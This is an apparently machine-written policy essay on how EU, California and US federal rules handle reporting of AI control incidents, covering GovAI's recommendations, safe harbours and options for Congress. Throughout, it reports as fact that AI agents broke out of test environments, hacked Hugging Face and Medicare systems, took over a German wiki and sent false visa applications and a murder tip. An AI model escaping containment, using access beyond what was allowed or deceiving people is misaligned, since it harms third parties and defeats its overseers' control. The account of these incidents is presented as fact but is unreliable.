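Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. They disagree partly over the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

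A more basic objection is that the Act may not cover the models at all. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A company becomes a "provider" with duties under the Act by placing a model on the EU market. If a model escapes during a test and the company never releases it, the duty to report serious incidents may never have applied.

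That reading would exempt the stage at which the worst known incidents have happened. A reasonable reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, so they are providers whatever the legal status of an experimental model, and the AI Office can ask them how they keep their models contained. The office appears to be taking roughly this approach. A court might still overturn a fine based on the behaviour of a model that was not on sale.

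OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property. The wiki activity dates from the spring, but the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay.

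Hennis, whose firm sells training on the AI Act, partly credits the Code of Practice. Developers that sign it accept that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Code also calls for them to reassess their safety plans after near misses that point to unacceptable risks, and it suggests watching public forums for signs of how their models behave. A developer that had watched such forums might have found the messages on the wikis before outside researchers did.

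Meta has not signed the Code, and xAI, the developer of Grok, has accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Tech Policy Press. The Trump administration has also become more critical of the EU's digital rules. If the AI Office fines an American developer over a test in California, it should expect a dispute with Washington as well as the company.

### The accord and the task force

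Washington's response to the same incidents began with a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- the company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
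- an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again;
- an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

All these reports stay with the company. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a developer could follow all four layers without telling the government that an agent had broken into a hospital. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. On the same day, Republican senators blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill to require reviews of advanced models.

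The administration's tone changed within two weeks, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, in October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

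No statute backs the demand that companies "must" report. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and there is no sign that Michael has published his process. The six companies that signed the accord would probably comply, since they want good relations with the White House. A smaller developer, or one already out of favour, might wait for legal advice before complying.

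The Department of Defense has secure communications and staff on duty overnight. But it also buys AI from some of the companies that would be reporting. Because it is used to keeping secrets, it may be slow to pass on warnings that hospitals and foreign governments need. A civilian agency that received a copy of each report could send those warnings.

### A wide definition without a duty

The day after the task force's meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Under the guidance, an agent's uninstructed actions must be significant to count as a control incident but, as Hoefer explains, they don't have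 to harm anyone outside the developer.

This definition is much wider than California's. It covers the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, and probably the agents' prohibited use of the internet around 26 May. The guidance also covers near misses and creates channels for sharing information about them and actual incidents with the three agencies. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart the system.

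California's binding duty therefore did not cover the year's best-known breach. The federal government has a definition that does cover it, but imposes no duty. A legislature could combine California's duty with the federal definition in a fairly short amendment.

Under the guidance, an agent's misbehavior is not a control incident if it happens mainly because an attacker fed the agent malicious instructions. Michael's process is meant to be broader and to include hacks and jailbreaks, in which somebody tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The guidance's distinction could cause trouble for whoever receives the first call, because the cause is often unknown for days, as it was at Hugging Face. Officials should accept the report before deciding how to classify it.

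The federal guidance could also affect California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the federal standard need not require any report to California. A company could then avoid some duplication by reporting only to Washington, but California would have to rely on federal officials to pass the report on.

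### GovAI's seven changes

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation usually called GovAI, published recommendations for both the American and European rules in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
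3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours that reward candid, early reports;
7. make developers plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second change would answer the European argument about unreleased models. Together with the first, it would also have required OpenAI to report the server failure of early July, before its agents entered Hugging Face. These two changes are the most valuable for early warning, and they need only new wording in existing laws.

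Independent investigations would come too late to stop an agent, but they might prevent the next incident. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation and mostly saw data from a single week. The EU's rules do not require even such a limited independent investigation. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that an independent agency investigate significant AI incidents, as transport safety boards do after crashes. It also wanted mandatory, voluntary and public reporting to run side by side, because health care's reliance on voluntary reports had left many incidents unrecorded.

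Some of this would be expensive, and not every incident needs it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice when a full report would interfere with containing the incident, and provide the details afterwards. They also think events like the Hugging Face breach could have more relaxed deadlines than the most severe emergencies. A later deadline is right for the full explanation but not for the notice, because OpenAI's tests ran for six days after Hugging Face had evicted the agents, and other platforms could have used those days to check their systems.

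### Should a candid report protect the company?

Hoefer warns that candid reports can help plaintiffs and prosecutors. A company that expects its report to be used against it in court will have lawyers review it first, and will send a short report late.

To encourage developers to report, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The Code of Practice offers weaker protection. It states that a report is not an admission, but this does not stop a court from reading the report.

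The objection is that legal protection for developers who report incidents can shield negligence. OpenAI's on-call staff saw a security alert on 27 June and let the test continue. If a prompt report had given the company immunity for whatever followed, it would have had less reason to stop the test, and Hugging Face might have had no claim for the cost of the break-in.

The law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them prove their case from logs, emails and witnesses. Reporting would then neither hurt the company's legal position nor shield it from liability for carelessness. This works only if the law also requires developers to keep the logs, so GovAI's fifth and sixth recommendations should be adopted together.

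The protection should also have limits. It could apply only to notices sent within, say, 24 hours of the first evidence, and lapse if the company left out something it knew. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have missed that deadline by four weeks. A company reporting the same failure for the third time should get less leniency than one reporting it for the first. Even with these limits, some victims would find it harder to prove their case. A pilot would show whether the extra warnings were worth that harm.

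### What the next Congress could do

When Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, they will be able to hold votes on reporting bills that Republicans could previously keep from a vote. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and all need either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump has so far resisted new AI safety rules.

A narrow reporting law is more likely to pass than mandatory reviews or licences. The White House has already told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, so it would be awkward to oppose a law that requires the same thing. The accord also leaves room for future laws. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the case for a reporting regime does not depend on the more alarming claims about AI, because the recent failures came from badly built test environments and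 old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. Members who dismiss talk of rogue superintelligence can therefore still support a rule about badly secured tests.

A federal law that copied California's definition and replaced the state laws would leave the country with one narrow reporting duty instead of three. A better bill would take the definition from the October guidance, count the reporting deadline from the first evidence of an incident, and name an office that takes reports at night.

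Without needing the president's signature, a congressional committee can also subpoena developers' incident logs and ask Michael to explain his process in public. This could establish how many control incidents companies have found but never reported, which no government currently knows, though it would not alert anyone to an attack in progress.
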